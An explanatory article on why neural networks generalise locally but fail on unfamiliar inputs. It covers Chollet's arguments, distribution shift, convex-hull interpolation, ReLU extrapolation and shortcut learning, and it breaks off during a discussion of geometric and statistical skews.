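# Local and extreme generalisation: why neural networks fail on unfamiliar inputs, and how far the gap with people has closed

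## What do local and extreme generalisation mean?

In machine learning, generalisation is a system's ability to handle cases that differ from those it was trained on. Local generalisation is the ability to handle new examples of a familiar task, provided they resemble the training examples. People show extreme generalisation when they deal with a kind of situation that nothing prepared them for. François Chollet, the AI researcher who created Keras, a widely used library for building neural networks, introduced both terms in 2017. He argued that the networks of the time were capable only of local generalisation, and that more data would not make them capable of extreme generalisation.

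### How a network learns, and how engineers test it

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. It turns one list of numbers (such as the brightness of every pixel in a photograph) into another (such as a score for "cat" and a score for "dog"). It does this in layers, each of which performs a fairly simple calculation on the output of the layer before. "Deep learning" means training networks that have many layers.

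Before training, the parameters are random and the outputs are useless. Training needs examples with known right answers, and a loss function, which is a formula for how bad an output is. Gradient descent then proceeds in small steps. The software computes the loss on a small batch of examples, works out for each parameter which direction of change would lower that loss, moves every parameter a little in that direction, and starts again with the next batch. Over many rounds this pushes down

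average loss = (1/n) × [loss on example 1 + … + loss on example n]

Statisticians call this average the empirical risk. Engineers care about the risk, which is the expected loss over everything that the same source of data could produce. Nobody has all of that data, so they use the training examples in its place.

A large network can reach a very low training loss by memorising, so a low training loss proves little. Engineers therefore hold back some of the data as a test set and measure accuracy on it after training. Every picture in the test set is new to the network, and a good score does show generalisation of a sort. But both piles of pictures came out of one collection. The score predicts performance in use only if the data in use come from the training distribution, meaning the same source with the same characteristic frequencies. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*,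 describes this assumption as a contract that deployment often breaks: a medical model moves to another hospital, or a vision system gets a new camera in a new climate. If P is the training distribution and Q the distribution in use, then

risk under Q = risk under P + the price of moving from P to Q

and an ordinary test set measures only the first term on the right.

The second term can make a classifier nearly useless. The textbook chapter *Environment and Distribution Shift* in *Dive into Deep Learning* describes a startup that was developing a blood test for a disease that mostly affects older men. The company had trouble getting blood from healthy older men, though not from sick patients, so it took its healthy samples from university students. A classifier could have told the two groups apart almost perfectly, because students differ from elderly patients in age, hormone levels, diet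 and drinking habits. It would have been little help in telling sick older men from healthy ones.

### Four ways for data to shift

Distribution shift is any difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is used on. The common types differ in which aspects of the data change.

Under covariate shift, the inputs change but the rule that links inputs to answers stays the same. Dive into Deep Learning gives the example of a classifier trained to tell cats from dogs in photographs and then tested on cartoons. A cartoon cat is still a cat, but its pixels are quite unlike a photograph's. Under label shift, the frequency of each answer changes but the inputs typical of that answer stay the same, as when a disease becomes more common but its symptoms don't change. Under concept shift, the right answer for the same input changes. Fizzy drinks have different names in different parts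 of the United States, so a translation system that is right in one region can be wrong in another.

In a subpopulation shift, every group in the test data also appears in the training data, but the proportions differ. *WILDS* (2020), a collection of datasets for studying shifts that arise in practice, includes online comments sorted by demographic group, and some of these groups are small minorities in the training data. A model can do well on the average comment and badly on comments from one of those groups, so models are scored on the group where they do worst. *WILDS* treats data from a hospital or wildlife camera that contributed nothing to training as a separate problem.

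No method copes with every shift. If the words "dog" and "cat" swapped meanings tomorrow, unlabelled pictures could not reveal the change, because the pictures would stay the same. Zhao proves a related limit. Suppose a region of inputs never occurs in training but does occur in use, and imagine two worlds where the right answers are opposite inside that region and identical everywhere else. The training data are the same in both worlds, so a learner ends up with the same function in both, and in at least one of them that function is wrong in the region. The proof also applies to people. Anyone who succeeds on unfamiliar inputs relies on an assumption about how they resemble familiar ones, and that assumption happens to hold. How well a network handles unfamiliar inputs therefore depends on which assumptions its design and training build in.

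### Chollet's argument of 2017

Chollet answered this question in *The limitations of deep learning*, an essay published on the Keras blog in May 2017. He describes a neural network geometrically. An input made of a thousand numbers is a point in a thousand-dimensional space, and each layer stretches or bends that space a little. Chollet compares the full sequence of layers to a person uncrumpling a ball of paper. Gradient descent works only if small changes have small, computable effects, so each layer's transformation has to be smooth. The network as a whole is therefore continuous, which means that it maps nearby inputs to nearby outputs.

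Dense sampling is needed because training corrects the function only at the training points. Since the function is continuous, its answers will also be approximately right between training points that lie close together, but nothing constrains its output far from them. On this account, a network can learn a task if a continuous transformation from inputs to answers exists, gradient descent can find it, and the training examples densely cover the space of inputs.

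Chollet's main example is a moon landing. A network learning the right launch parameters for a rocket would need thousands or even millions of trial launches to cover the range of possibilities. People instead worked out the physics, which gives a solution that works within a few attempts. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the network, since the engineers start with centuries of other people's physics and the network starts with nothing. That objection applies less to Chollet's second example. A network controlling a human body would have to die thousands of times in traffic before it learned to avoid cars, and would need to relearn most of its skill in a new city.

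He called the network's ability "local generalization", and wrote that the network's outputs stop making sense when inputs differ "even slightly" from the training data. He used "extreme generalization" to mean adapting to new situations with very little or no new data. He wrote that people can do this because they build abstract models of the world and use them to work through hypothetical cases.

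Chollet's argument has a gap, because continuity alone does not make a function wrong far from its data. The rule "double the number" is continuous, and a learner that arrived at it from ten examples between 0 and 1 would still be right at a million. The argument also requires that gradient descent, out of all the continuous functions that fit the training points, tends to settle on one that is right only near them. The essay supports this with examples of captioning systems that produced absurd captions for slightly unusual pictures, and of a panda photograph that a network classified as a gibbon after a change too small for people to notice. These examples make the claim plausible for the networks of 2017, but they don't show that it follows from the geometry.

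The essay also made predictions, and their wording matters because people still argue over them:

- Given hundreds of thousands or even millions of product descriptions, each paired with the source code that engineers wrote for it, no amount of training would yield a network able to "simply read a product description and generate the appropriate codebase".
- Anything that requires reasoning (his examples were programming and applying the scientific method), along with long-term planning and algorithm-like manipulation of data, was out of reach "no matter how much data you throw at them".
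- Learning even a sorting algorithm was "tremendously difficult", which is weaker than impossible.
- More layers and more training data could "only superficially palliate some of these issues".

Chollet presented the list as limits on "current" techniques, so a defender could argue that it doesn't cover later ones. But his reason was that a network is a chain of continuous transformations, which is as true of today's networks as of those of 2017. Systems built around deep networks now write codebases from written descriptions, so the first prediction, read literally, has failed. In the 2025 edition of his textbook, *Deep Learning with Python*, Chollet kept the general claim, with digit addition and sorting as his examples. He wrote that models four or five orders of magnitude larger than those of 2017 had brought no progress on the underlying problems, though he made an exception for systems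 that search or learn while they solve a task.

### The spectrum of 2019

The terms "local" and "extreme" generalisation left out many cases in between, so Chollet (2019) proposed a spectrum of four levels in *On the Measure of Intelligence*.

| Level | What the system handles | Chollet's example |
|---|---|---|
| None | Only cases with no uncertainty left in them | A program that plays tic-tac-toe by exhaustive search |
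| Local | New examples from a known distribution, for one task or a fixed set of tasks, given dense training data | A classifier that tells unseen cat pictures from unseen dog pictures |
| Broad | Situations its makers could not foresee, within one wide family of tasks | A robot that enters a random kitchen and makes coffee |
| Extreme | Entirely new tasks that share only abstract features with earlier ones | Human beings, and possibly other intelligent species |

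In the first row, Chollet counts a sorting program with a proof of correctness as showing no generalisation, even though it works on every list, because nothing about the next list is uncertain in a way that matters. Generalisation in his sense is a response to novelty, so a system can be entirely reliable without it. At the other end of the spectrum, "extreme" generalisation covers tasks within human experience, a narrower range than "universal" would imply.

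The paper also distinguishes two kinds of generalisation by who finds the situation new. In system-centric generalisation, the situation is new to the system. The usual test set measures this. Developer-aware generalisation requires that the situation also be new to the people who built the system. The stricter standard matters because developers can do the adapting themselves and build the result into the system. In the 1960s, a program called ANALOGY solved geometric puzzles of the kind found in intelligence tests, but its programmer had studied such puzzles and written the method into the code. Chollet credits the programmer with the intelligence. People meet the stricter standard if evolution is treated as their developer, because they now handle situations that no human being encountered while the species was evolving.

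Data can substitute for a programmer's foresight. Chollet imagines a lookup table that stores past situations with the correct response to each and, for any new situation, returns the response stored for the most similar one. The table barely generalises, but with unlimited data it would master any video game, because some stored situation would always be close enough. He thought the deep networks of 2019 were conceptually similar, and pointed to OpenAI Five, which had trained on 45,000 years' worth of play of the video game Dota 2 and beaten top human players. When the public got access, players well below champion level found reliable ways to beat it within days. He allowed that later methods derived from deep learning might generalise more strongly, but asked anyone who claimed this to measure generalisation directly instead of pointing to high skill.

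### Intelligence as efficiency

If enough data or enough built-in knowledge can buy any level of skill, skill is a poor measure of intelligence. Chollet proposed to measure how efficiently a system acquires skill. Simplified, each task contributes

value of the task × skill reached × generalisation difficulty ÷ (priors + experience)

and the system's intelligence is the average over a chosen range of tasks. The full formula also weights each possible course of training by its probability, so a learner that succeeds only some of the time scores lower.

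Chollet defines the last three quantities using the lengths of computer programs. Let S be the shortest program that performs the task well enough during the test.

Generalisation difficulty is the share of S that is still missing when one already has the untrained learner and the shortest program that does as well as possible on the training examples. It runs from 0 to 1. Chollet illustrates the idea with points on a line. The training points are −0.75, labelled False, and 0.15, labelled True, and a short program fits both by labelling a point True if it is above zero. A third point, −0.1, is also labelled True, and the short program gets it wrong. A longer program that stores both training points and copies the label of the nearer one gets it right. The task has some generalisation difficulty because the shortest program that fits the training points fails on the new one.

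Priors are the share of S that the learner contains before training. Knowledge irrelevant to the task hardly counts towards them. Experience is the total relevant information that training offers, counting at each step only what is new to the learner.

That last condition separates fast learners from slow ones. Suppose two learners go through the same hundred examples and finish with the same skill, with priors of 0.1 for both and a generalisation difficulty of 0.5. The first learns everything useful from ten examples, for an experience of 0.9, and the other ninety add nothing because they contain nothing new to it. The second takes in so little from each example that the same information repeatedly counts as new, and its experience comes to 3.9. With value and skill set at 1, the first scores 0.5 ÷ (0.1 + 0.9) = 0.5 and the second 0.5 ÷ (0.1 + 3.9) = 0.125. The first is therefore four times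 as intelligent on this task by this formula, though both would get the same mark in an exam at the end.

No one can compute these numbers for a real system. In his critique *On a measure of intelligence*, the logician Gurevich (2024) points out that the length of the shortest program is uncomputable and that no computable function even approximates it to within a fixed error. He also shows that the ratios depend on the programming language. If a task's generalisation difficulty is 1/100 in one language, switching to a language in which both lengths are greater by a million changes it to 1,000,001/1,000,100, so the task goes from almost no difficulty to almost the maximum. Gurevich notes that Chollet proves no theorems with this apparatus, and doubts that his approach needs the apparatus, but accepts that efficiency in acquiring skills is one manifestation of intelligence. The computer scientist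 Leslie Valiant, whom Gurevich consulted, was more sceptical and asked what real-world phenomenon the model corresponds to.

The objections show that the formula can't be used for measurement, but they are less serious if it is treated as a list of what a fair comparison has to control. Chollet claimed only that the definition was useful, not that it was the one true definition. His practical advice doesn't involve program lengths. He recommends comparing systems on the same range of tasks, at a level of skill they can all reach and with similar prior knowledge, to see which needs the least experience. In such a comparison, the rocket engineers' knowledge of physics would count against them. Chollet tried to meet these conditions with ARC, the set of puzzles he published with the paper and the first of the ARC-AGI tests.

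### Where the outside begins

The meaning of "local" changed between 2017 and 2019. In the 2017 essay it was a criticism, that a network's outputs go wrong on inputs slightly unlike its training data. In the 2019 paper, local generalisation is an achievement, defined as success on new examples from a known distribution. Both can be true of one network, but neither implies the other. A classifier that gets 98% of held-out photographs right generalises locally by the 2019 definition. Whether it is brittle depends on how well it handles unfamiliar inputs such as cartoons, where it might get 95% or only 50% right.

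People can also easily misjudge where the training distribution ends. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives the example of a vision model that learned from daytime images and then has to work at night. A driver sees the same street, but the night images are outside the model's training distribution. They would be inside it if the training set had contained plenty of night scenes. In *Deep Learning with Python*, Chollet treats lighting and camera angle as "known unknowns", which a network can handle if its developers anticipated them and the training data cover them extensively.

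This makes the claim of brittleness too easy to defend, because one can explain any failure by saying that the input lay outside the training distribution, and any success by saying that it lay inside. To test the claim, researchers have to name the two sources of data beforehand and then measure how far accuracy falls between them. That is feasible for cats and cartoons. It is much harder for a model trained on a large part of the internet because, as Zhao observes, the mixture of data is usually opaque and it is hard to state exactly which distributions it covers.

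## What does a network do where it has no training data?

The convex hull of the training examples is a standard way to mark which inputs lie outside them. It is the smallest region that contains all the examples and has no dents or holes. For points on a sheet of paper, it is the area inside a rubber band stretched around them. A new point lies in the hull exactly when it is a weighted average of the old points, with no negative weights. Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021), in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, call a prediction interpolation if the new input is inside the hull and extrapolation if it is outside. They concluded that image classifiers, even very good ones, almost always extrapolate by this definition.

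### Inside or outside the hull

The hull of a realistic dataset covers very little of a high-dimensional space. On a line, a new point falls outside the hull of nine earlier points from the same source only if it is the smallest or largest of the ten, which happens one time in five. Each further dimension adds directions in which a point can fall outside. Balestriero and colleagues cite a theorem that if fewer than about 2^(d/2)/d points are drawn evenly from a ball in d dimensions, the chance that a new point lands in their hull goes to zero as d grows. For d = 100, that threshold is about 11 trillion points. ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, has about a million training pictures of 150,528 numbers each. *On the expected number of facets for the convex hull of samples* (2024) extends the result to other distributions, for which the required number of samples also grows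 at least exponentially with the dimension.

The usual reply is that most arrangements of pixels look like static, and realistic pictures form a manifold, a curved surface with far fewer dimensions than there are pixels. When a head turns, thousands of pixels change, but one number (the angle) describes the whole change. Networks may interpolate along that surface.

Balestriero and colleagues anticipated this and tested it in two ways. First they sampled points from a curve that bends through many dimensions. Although a single number gives a position on the curve, the number of samples needed still grew exponentially with the dimension of the smallest flat space containing it. Then they used ResNet18, an image network trained on ImageNet, which computes 512 numbers ("features") for each picture before classifying it. With 10 randomly chosen features, 90% of ImageNet test pictures fell inside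 the hull of the training pictures. With 20 features, 26% did, and with 30, only 1%. Yousefzadeh (2022), in *Over-parameterization*, also found that test images fell outside the hull in a 64-dimensional feature space.

Bonnasse-Gahot (2022), in *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, argues that earlier work tested for interpolation in the wrong coordinates. For example, two units in a network might respond to the same quantity, one most strongly at a low value and the other at a higher value. As the quantity rises between these values, the pair of activities traces an arc. If the training points are the two ends of the arc, their convex hull is the straight line between them, and every other point of the arc lies off that line. Each value in between is therefore interpolation in terms of the quantity but extrapolation in terms of the activities.

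To recover such hidden quantities, he used an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input to a few numbers and then reconstructs the input from them. He applied it to the last hidden layer, 128 units wide, of small networks that classified handwritten digits or small photographs, and fed the reconstruction back into the original network. Four to eight numbers were enough to preserve the network's accuracy. With those numbers as coordinates, nearly all test pictures lay inside the hull of the training data.

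This doesn't settle the matter, because whether a point lies inside the hull depends on the coordinates. Rotating or stretching the space doesn't change which points are inside, but bending it can, and an autoencoder bends it. Balestriero and colleagues had warned about this. They took the corners of a high-dimensional cube, none of which lies in the hull of the others, and showed that eight common methods for drawing such data in two dimensions don't preserve this property. In Bonnasse-Gahot's experiments, about half of the test pictures fell outside the hull when the autoencoder reduced each picture to 16 numbers.

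Using those 16-number versions, he found that the distance from a test picture to the nearest training picture predicted whether the network would classify it correctly. Whether the picture was inside the hull did not predict this reliably. The network was usually right about a picture just outside the hull if it was close to a training example. Barbiero, Squillero and Tonda (2020), in *Modeling Generalization in Machine Learning*, point out that such a point can be easier to classify than one inside the hull where examples are sparse. They still found the hull informative in their study of 109 datasets, which were mostly much smaller.

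Balestriero and colleagues are right that a network can predict well outside the convex hull of its training data. But their test pictures came from the same source as the training pictures, so their results don't show that networks predict well far from that data. The evidence on distance fits Chollet's claim that networks generalise locally, at least for the small classifiers that Bonnasse-Gahot tested.

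What counts as close also depends on the trained network. Guo, He and Morel (2026), in *On Interpolation Formulas Describing Neural Network Generalization*, extend a formula that the computer scientist Pedro Domingos introduced in 2020 for models trained by gradient descent. In words,

output for a new input = output before training + sum over training examples of (correction for that example × its similarity to the new input)

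with the corrections accumulated over the whole of training. Two inputs are similar if the parameter changes that raise the output for one also raise it for the other, so two pictures can be similar although their pixels are far apart. One could say on this basis that trained networks only ever interpolate between their examples. The formula holds equally for sensible and absurd outputs, though, so it can't tell anyone which to expect.

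### A straight line beyond the last breakpoint

The network's arithmetic gives a more definite prediction. Many networks are built from rectified linear units, or ReLUs. Each unit computes a weighted sum of its inputs, adds a constant called a bias, and outputs the result, or zero if the result is negative. With a single input x, the unit's output is zero on one side of some point and a sloping line on the other. A network with one layer of these units adds up such bent lines, so its output consists of straight pieces that meet at breakpoints, at most one per unit. Deeper networks can have many more pieces, but still a finite number.

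Suppose that a network has learned x² from examples between −3 and 3, with breakpoints at the integers in between and the exact answer at each integer. For positive x it computes

x + 2 × max(0, x − 1) + 2 × max(0, x − 2)

and the negative side mirrors this. The fit is good, with an error of at most 0.25 anywhere in the interval. The last piece runs from 4 at x = 2 to 9 at x = 3, so its slope is 5. No later breakpoint bends it, and beyond 3 the output is 9 + 5(x − 3).

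| x | x² | Fit with breakpoints at the integers | Perfect fit up to 3, then a straight line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| 4 | 16 | 14 | 15 |
| 6 | 36 | 24 | 27 |
| 10 | 100 | 44 | 51 |

Adding more units and more data on the same interval helps very little. Even with infinitely many pieces inside the interval, the network would continue past x = 3 with a slope of 6, the slope of x² at that point, and its prediction at x = 10 would still be too low by almost half.

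In *Exactness at Inference*, Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026) measured how extra data helps by training twelve-unit ReLU networks on x² over this interval. When they increased the number of training examples from 5 to 150, the error inside the interval fell from 0.399 to 0.052, while the number of breakpoints in use rose only from 10 to 12. Most of the improvement came from placing the breakpoints better. The same geometry explains why networks with many inputs need so much data. To keep the error below ε, the linear pieces must be roughly √ε wide along every axis, which takes about ε^(−d/2) pieces in d dimensions. For an error of 0.01, that is about ten pieces with one input and ten billion with ten inputs.

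The output of a sigmoid unit levels off at both ends, and a sigmoid network that Rocha and colleagues trained on x² flattened out near 20 on one side and 23 on the other. Dakhmouche and Gorji (2025) prove in *Why Can't Neural Networks Master Extrapolation?* that networks with one input and sigmoid or tanh units (also S-shaped) approach a constant exponentially fast as the input moves away from the training interval. GELU units, smooth relatives of the ReLU that are common in language models, behave more like ReLUs. At x = 200, where x² is 40,000, a GELU network returned about 1,100.

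The straight continuation is correct if the true function is made of straight pieces and the training data contain every bend. Rocha and colleagues give the example of |x|, the size of a number without its sign, which consists of two straight lines that meet at zero. A ReLU network trained on an interval around zero continues it with almost no error. A large enough ReLU network can exactly represent a sawtooth with fifty teeth, but after training on only three of the teeth it will not produce the other forty-seven.

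Rocha and colleagues conclude from such cases that a model generalises outside its training distribution only if its computation has the same structure as the process that generated the data. This is plausible if the answers must be exact at any distance from the training data, but too strict if they only need to be useful. Their GELU network stayed fairly close to x² out to x = 6, twice as far as its training data reached.

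### When the straight line is right

A network could in principle have breakpoints well outside its training data, so the fact that it is straight eventually does not reveal how soon. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, proved that it happens quickly. Choose any direction v from the origin (the point where all inputs are zero) and move a distance t along it. For a ReLU network f with two layers,

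[f((t + h)v) − f(tv)] ÷ h → β as t grows

where h is any further distance along the same line and β is a fixed slope for that direction. The difference between the two sides shrinks in proportion to 1/t. The proof applies to an idealised case, in which the network is infinitely wide and gradient descent takes infinitely small steps. Training then becomes equivalent to kernel regression, a simpler method with an exact solution. Xu and colleagues checked the result on ordinary networks of various depths and widths. Outside the training range, straight lines fitted the predictions with an R² above 0.99, where 1 is a perfect fit.

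The networks accordingly failed on quadratic, cosine and square-root functions and did well on linear ones. A second theorem shows that the idealised network converges to the true function everywhere as the number of examples grows, provided that the function is linear and the training distribution covers one connected region that extends in every direction from the origin. This partly fills the gap in Chollet's argument, because such a network, trained on enough numbers on both sides of zero, would learn to double any number, however large.

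It is hard for training data to cover every direction. When Xu and colleagues allowed only positive values for some inputs, or held one input constant, the errors outside the training data became much larger, even though the function was still linear. With one input held constant, the data lie in a flat slice of the space and don't determine the function's values elsewhere. In *Interpolation, Extrapolation, Hyperpolation*, Ord (2024) argues that prediction at points off the slice deserves its own name, "hyperpolation", because these points lie neither between the known points nor beyond them in a direction along which they vary. Real datasets often have such gaps. If every camel in a collection of photographs stands in a desert, the collection has no examples of camels elsewhere, and training can favour a rule that depends on the sand.

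Engineers can also build the nonlinear part of a problem into the network, provided they know in advance what it is, so that the network has to learn only the linear part. In the experiments of Xu and colleagues, a two-layer network whose units squared their inputs extrapolated quadratic functions well. A four-layer network of the same units did not, because repeated squaring produces higher powers. They argued that a similar approach works for finding shortest routes. The standard method repeatedly adds the length of a road to the distance already travelled and keeps the smallest total. If the designer builds in the step "keep the smallest", the network has to learn only addition, which is linear, and it can then handle maps larger than those in training.

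### Drift towards a constant

Image classifiers seem to behave quite differently. In *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) found that as inputs became less like the training data, a network's outputs became more alike. They moved towards what Kang and colleagues call the optimal constant solution, the answer with the lowest average loss on the training data if the network must give the same answer to every input. For a classifier, this means giving each class a probability equal to its frequency in the training data, which is 10% each for ten equally common classes. For a network trained to predict a number using squared error, it means giving the average of the training answers.

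Kang and colleagues observed the drift on eight datasets. Their tests included photographs with added noise, sketches in place of photographs, and product reviews by people who had written none of the training reviews. They measured how unfamiliar a set of inputs was by training a simple second model to distinguish it from the training data. The more easily the second model could do this, the closer the first network's outputs came to the constant.

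Kang and colleagues attribute the drift to how signals pass through the layers. Training adjusts each layer's weights to patterns that are common in the training data. An unfamiliar input matches those patterns less well, so the signal it produces shrinks from layer to layer. The biases, which do not depend on the input, then make up most of the output. In the networks that Kang and colleagues examined, the biases alone produced something close to the optimal constant.

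The output does not always drift toward the constant. Someone who deliberately alters a picture to mislead the network can make the internal signals larger instead of smaller, and the output then moves away from it. Random black and white specks had the same effect on a network that estimated people's ages from photographs. It predicted higher ages as the specks increased, possibly because it had learned to treat uneven texture as wrinkles.

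Where the drift occurs, engineers can use it to make a system more cautious. Kang and colleagues trained networks to predict the reward for each possible answer, with +1 for a correct class, −4 for a wrong one and 0 for declining to answer. With ten equally common classes, the best constant predictions are the average rewards, which are −3.5 for naming any given class and 0 for declining. As the pictures became less like the training data, the predictions approached these values and the system declined more often. A standard classifier in the same test almost never declined.

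The straight lines that Xu and colleagues found and the drift that Kang and colleagues found are compatible, because the inputs are unfamiliar in different ways. Xu and colleagues keep the pattern of the input fixed and increase its size without limit. Kang and colleagues' experiments change the pattern, while the size stays bounded because no pixel can be brighter than white. A ReLU network without biases can show both behaviours. Doubling every input number doubles its output, so the output follows a straight line in every direction from the origin. The slope depends on the direction, and it can be close to zero for a pattern absent from the training data.

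A network's output far from its training data also depends on whether it contains layer normalisation, a step in many modern networks that rescales the numbers within a layer to a standard average and spread. Once an input is large, making it larger hardly changes the result of this step. In *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation*, Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne (2025) proved that in infinitely wide networks, one such step anywhere in the network keeps the output bounded for every possible input, on average over random starting parameters. For ReLU networks without it, they proved that some training set makes the output grow without limit. In experiments with ordinary networks on sine, linear and quadratic functions, the network without layer normalisation continued the last trend in the data, while the outputs of those with it soon flattened out.

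A bounded output is safer in a robot arm, where an extreme value could cause an accident, but it is not necessarily more accurate. On the linear function, only the plain network continued the line correctly. Layer normalisation does not explain the drift towards a constant, since Kang and colleagues saw the signals shrink in much the same way in networks with and without it.

### Functions that agree on the data

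Nothing in the training data makes the straight line or the constant wrong. The function sin(x) and the polynomial

x − x³/6 + x⁵/120 − x⁷/5,040 + x⁹/362,880

differ by less than 0.007 everywhere between −π and π. The polynomial is the start of the Taylor series of the sine, an endless sum that equals it exactly. Outside the interval the two separate fast. At 2π the sine is 0 and the polynomial is about 12, and at 3π the sine is 0 again and the polynomial is almost 800.

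Aguilar, Hoelscher and colleagues (2026), in *Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?*, use this pair to show why good performance on the training interval can't identify the right continuation. Suppose that someone has n noisy measurements from the interval and must decide which of two functions produced them. If ε is the typical gap between the functions there and σ is the typical size of the noise, then in the harder of the two cases the chance of a correct decision is at most

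Φ(√n × ε ÷ 2σ)

where Φ is the standard normal distribution function, which equals 0.5 at zero. For the sine and the polynomial, ε is about 0.0015. With 100 measurements and noise of 0.1, no method can guarantee more than a 53% chance of being right, barely better than a coin toss. A 95% chance would take more than 50,000 measurements. The limit applies to every selection method that uses only data from the interval, including an ordinary test set.

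Ord notes that infinitely many functions pass through any set of points, and that these functions disagree between the points as well as beyond them. Logic alone therefore makes interpolation no safer than extrapolation. People and algorithms choose among the functions using a prior, such as a preference for smooth or simple ones. The choice of prior matters much less between closely spaced points than far from the data.

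Networks can fail even when the data are free of noise and contain the answer. Aguilar and colleagues trained a network with five hidden layers on exact values of the sine between −π and π. Its average error was 0.3% of the average size of the true values in that range, but 155.9% between π and 3π. Its output levelled off there, so it had learned neither the sine nor the polynomial.

A model already trained on other data has a different prior. TimesFM, a forecasting model trained in advance on many series of measurements, continued the sine with an error of only 8.9%. When Aguilar and colleagues gave it values from the polynomial, it continued those as a sine too, with an error of 99.8%. Its earlier training had biased it towards repeating patterns, which helps only when the pattern repeats.

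A few measurements from just outside the training interval can identify the right description of the data more reliably than thousands from inside it. Aguilar and colleagues had a method choose among four descriptions of data from a sine function. Testing the candidates on points just past the edge of the interval identified the right description in every trial. Cross-validation, which tests on held-back points from inside the interval, identified it in 81% of trials.

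### Changing the coordinates

Aguilar and colleagues then trained the same network on the sine again, but gave it the pair (sin x, cos x) instead of x. This pair is a point on a circle, and it goes around once each time x increases by 2π. Values of x between π and 3π therefore give points that the training data already cover, so the network interpolates on the circle instead of extrapolating in x. Its error over that range fell from 155.9% to 0.3%.

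The example makes the problem look easier than it is, because one of the two new inputs is already the correct output. The choice of inputs still includes the essential assumption that the function repeats every 2π, which the training data alone did not supply.

Planets offer a fairer test. By Kepler's third law, the time that a planet takes to orbit its star depends on its distance a from the star and the star's mass M, and in logarithms the relation is a straight line:

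log(orbital period) = 1.5 × log a − 0.5 × log M + constant

Aguilar and colleagues trained models on 1,881 known planets that orbit within half the Earth–Sun distance of their stars, and tested them on 481 that orbit farther out. A network given the raw distances and masses had an error of 79.0% on the farther planets. Linear regression on the logarithms had an error of 3.8% and recovered the two coefficients as 1.493 and −0.493, but a network given the logarithms still had an error of 60.9%. Unlike the circle, logarithms leave distant planets outside the range of the training data, so the model must also extend a straight line correctly, which this network did not do.

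The same approach works on some images. Hospitals stain tissue samples with dyes, and the colours vary between hospitals. Aguilar and colleagues trained a network to recognise tumours in samples from three hospitals. Given a random tumour image and a random normal image, the network scored the tumour higher 99.8% of the time in those hospitals, but only 75.4% of the time in a hospital that was not in the training data. When they first converted every image to one standard set of dye colours, using what is known about how dyes absorb light, the second figure rose to 98.4%. An arbitrary colour conversion lowered it to 63.1%.

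Partly correct coordinates are less predictable. In an artificial problem with repeating functions, coordinates whose frequency was wrong by 10% gave an error of 0.258 outside the training data, compared with 0.008 for the exact frequency and 0.554 for raw inputs. This failure could not be detected from the error on familiar inputs, which was 0.004 with the wrong frequency, half as large as with the exact one. In a related problem with four interacting inputs, converting only some of them to circles was worse than converting none.

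## Why does training favour rules that fail outside the training data?

Many rules can fit the same training data, and gradient descent often finds one that nobody intended. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) call a rule a shortcut if it works on the training data and on an ordinary test set but fails on data from a different source, where the intended rule would still work. They describe a network that detected pneumonia in chest X-rays from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to recognise which hospital a scan came from, for example by a metal token visible in the image. Pneumonia was more common at some hospitals than at others, so the network could predict it reasonably well from the hospital alone.

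### Cows on grass, camels on sand

Suppose a training set has equal numbers of cows and camels, with 95% of the cows on grass and 95% of the camels on sand. The rule "grass means cow, sand means camel" uses only the background, yet it is right on 95% of the training pictures and 95% of any test set from the same source. Pasting the animals onto grass or sand at random lowers its accuracy to 50%, and swapping the backgrounds, so that 95% of the cows are on sand and 95% of the camels on grass, lowers it to 5%.

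Sometimes nothing in the training data rules out the shortcut. Geirhos and colleagues trained a small network to tell stars from moons, using pictures in which the stars were always at the top right or bottom left and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network learned the positions, and its accuracy fell to chance when the shapes moved. Shape and position fitted the training pictures equally well, so only a prior could have led the network to use shape.

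The example of the cows and camels is harder to explain. The background rule gets one training picture in twenty wrong, while a rule based on the animal's shape could get every picture right. Minimising the average loss should therefore lead a network to use shape alone, but networks trained on such data still depend on the background.

### Two skews in the data

Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020), in *Understanding the failure modes of out-of-distribution generalization*, looked for the cause by making the task as easy as they could. In their setting the shape features predict every label perfectly, a linear rule is enough to use them, and the background has only two values. The classifier computes

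score = (shape weights × shape features) + v × background + constant

where the background is +1 for grass and −1 for sand, and a positive score means "cow". After very long training, gradient descent divides the pictures in the same way as the classifier with the smallest weights that still puts every training picture at least 1 away from zero on the correct side. Large weights are therefore a cost, and a classifier that can get by with smaller ones wins.

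This is where the background becomes useful. Nagarajan and colleagues found, on handwritten digits and small photographs, that fitting more examples takes larger weights. They suspect that a bigger dataset contains more of the rare and difficult cases. Separating all the cows from all the camels by shape is thus expensive, but separating only the few animals on unusual backgrounds is cheap. The smallest total comes from using the background for the majority and enough shape to correct the minority. Nagarajan and colleagues call the difference between the two costs a geometric skew, and prove that v is at least

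1 − 2 × √(size of shape weights needed for the minority ÷ size needed for all pictures)

If the ratio under the root is 1/100, v is at least 0.8. Moving a cow with a score of 1 from grass to sand then lowers its score by at least 2 × 0.8, to −0.6 or less. The classifier now labels the cow a camel, although it labelled every training picture correctly.

A second effect, the statistical skew, arises even when shape is too simple for this to happen. Let shape be a single number, +1 for a cow and −1 for a camel. The classifier with the smallest weights now gives the background no weight, but gradient descent takes a very long time to reach it. All weights start at zero, so every picture has the same loss, and the first step changes each weight in proportion to how well its feature agrees with the labels on average. This average is 1 for shape, which always agrees, and 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.9 for the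 background, which agrees 95% of the time. After one step, the background already has nine tenths of the weight of shape.

Later steps correct this, because the animals on unusual backgrounds now have the highest loss. But the steps shrink as the loss falls. Nagarajan and colleagues prove that the background's weight relative to shape declines only in proportion to 1/ln t, where t is the training time. At that rate, the ratio after a million steps is half what it was after a thousand, and it doesn't halve again until step one trillion.

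The leftover weight is harmless on familiar pictures. Just after the first step, a cow on sand scores 1 − 0.9 = 0.1 and is still classified correctly. A cow on unusually bright sand, with a background value of −1.2, scores 1 − 1.08 = −0.08 and is classified as a camel.

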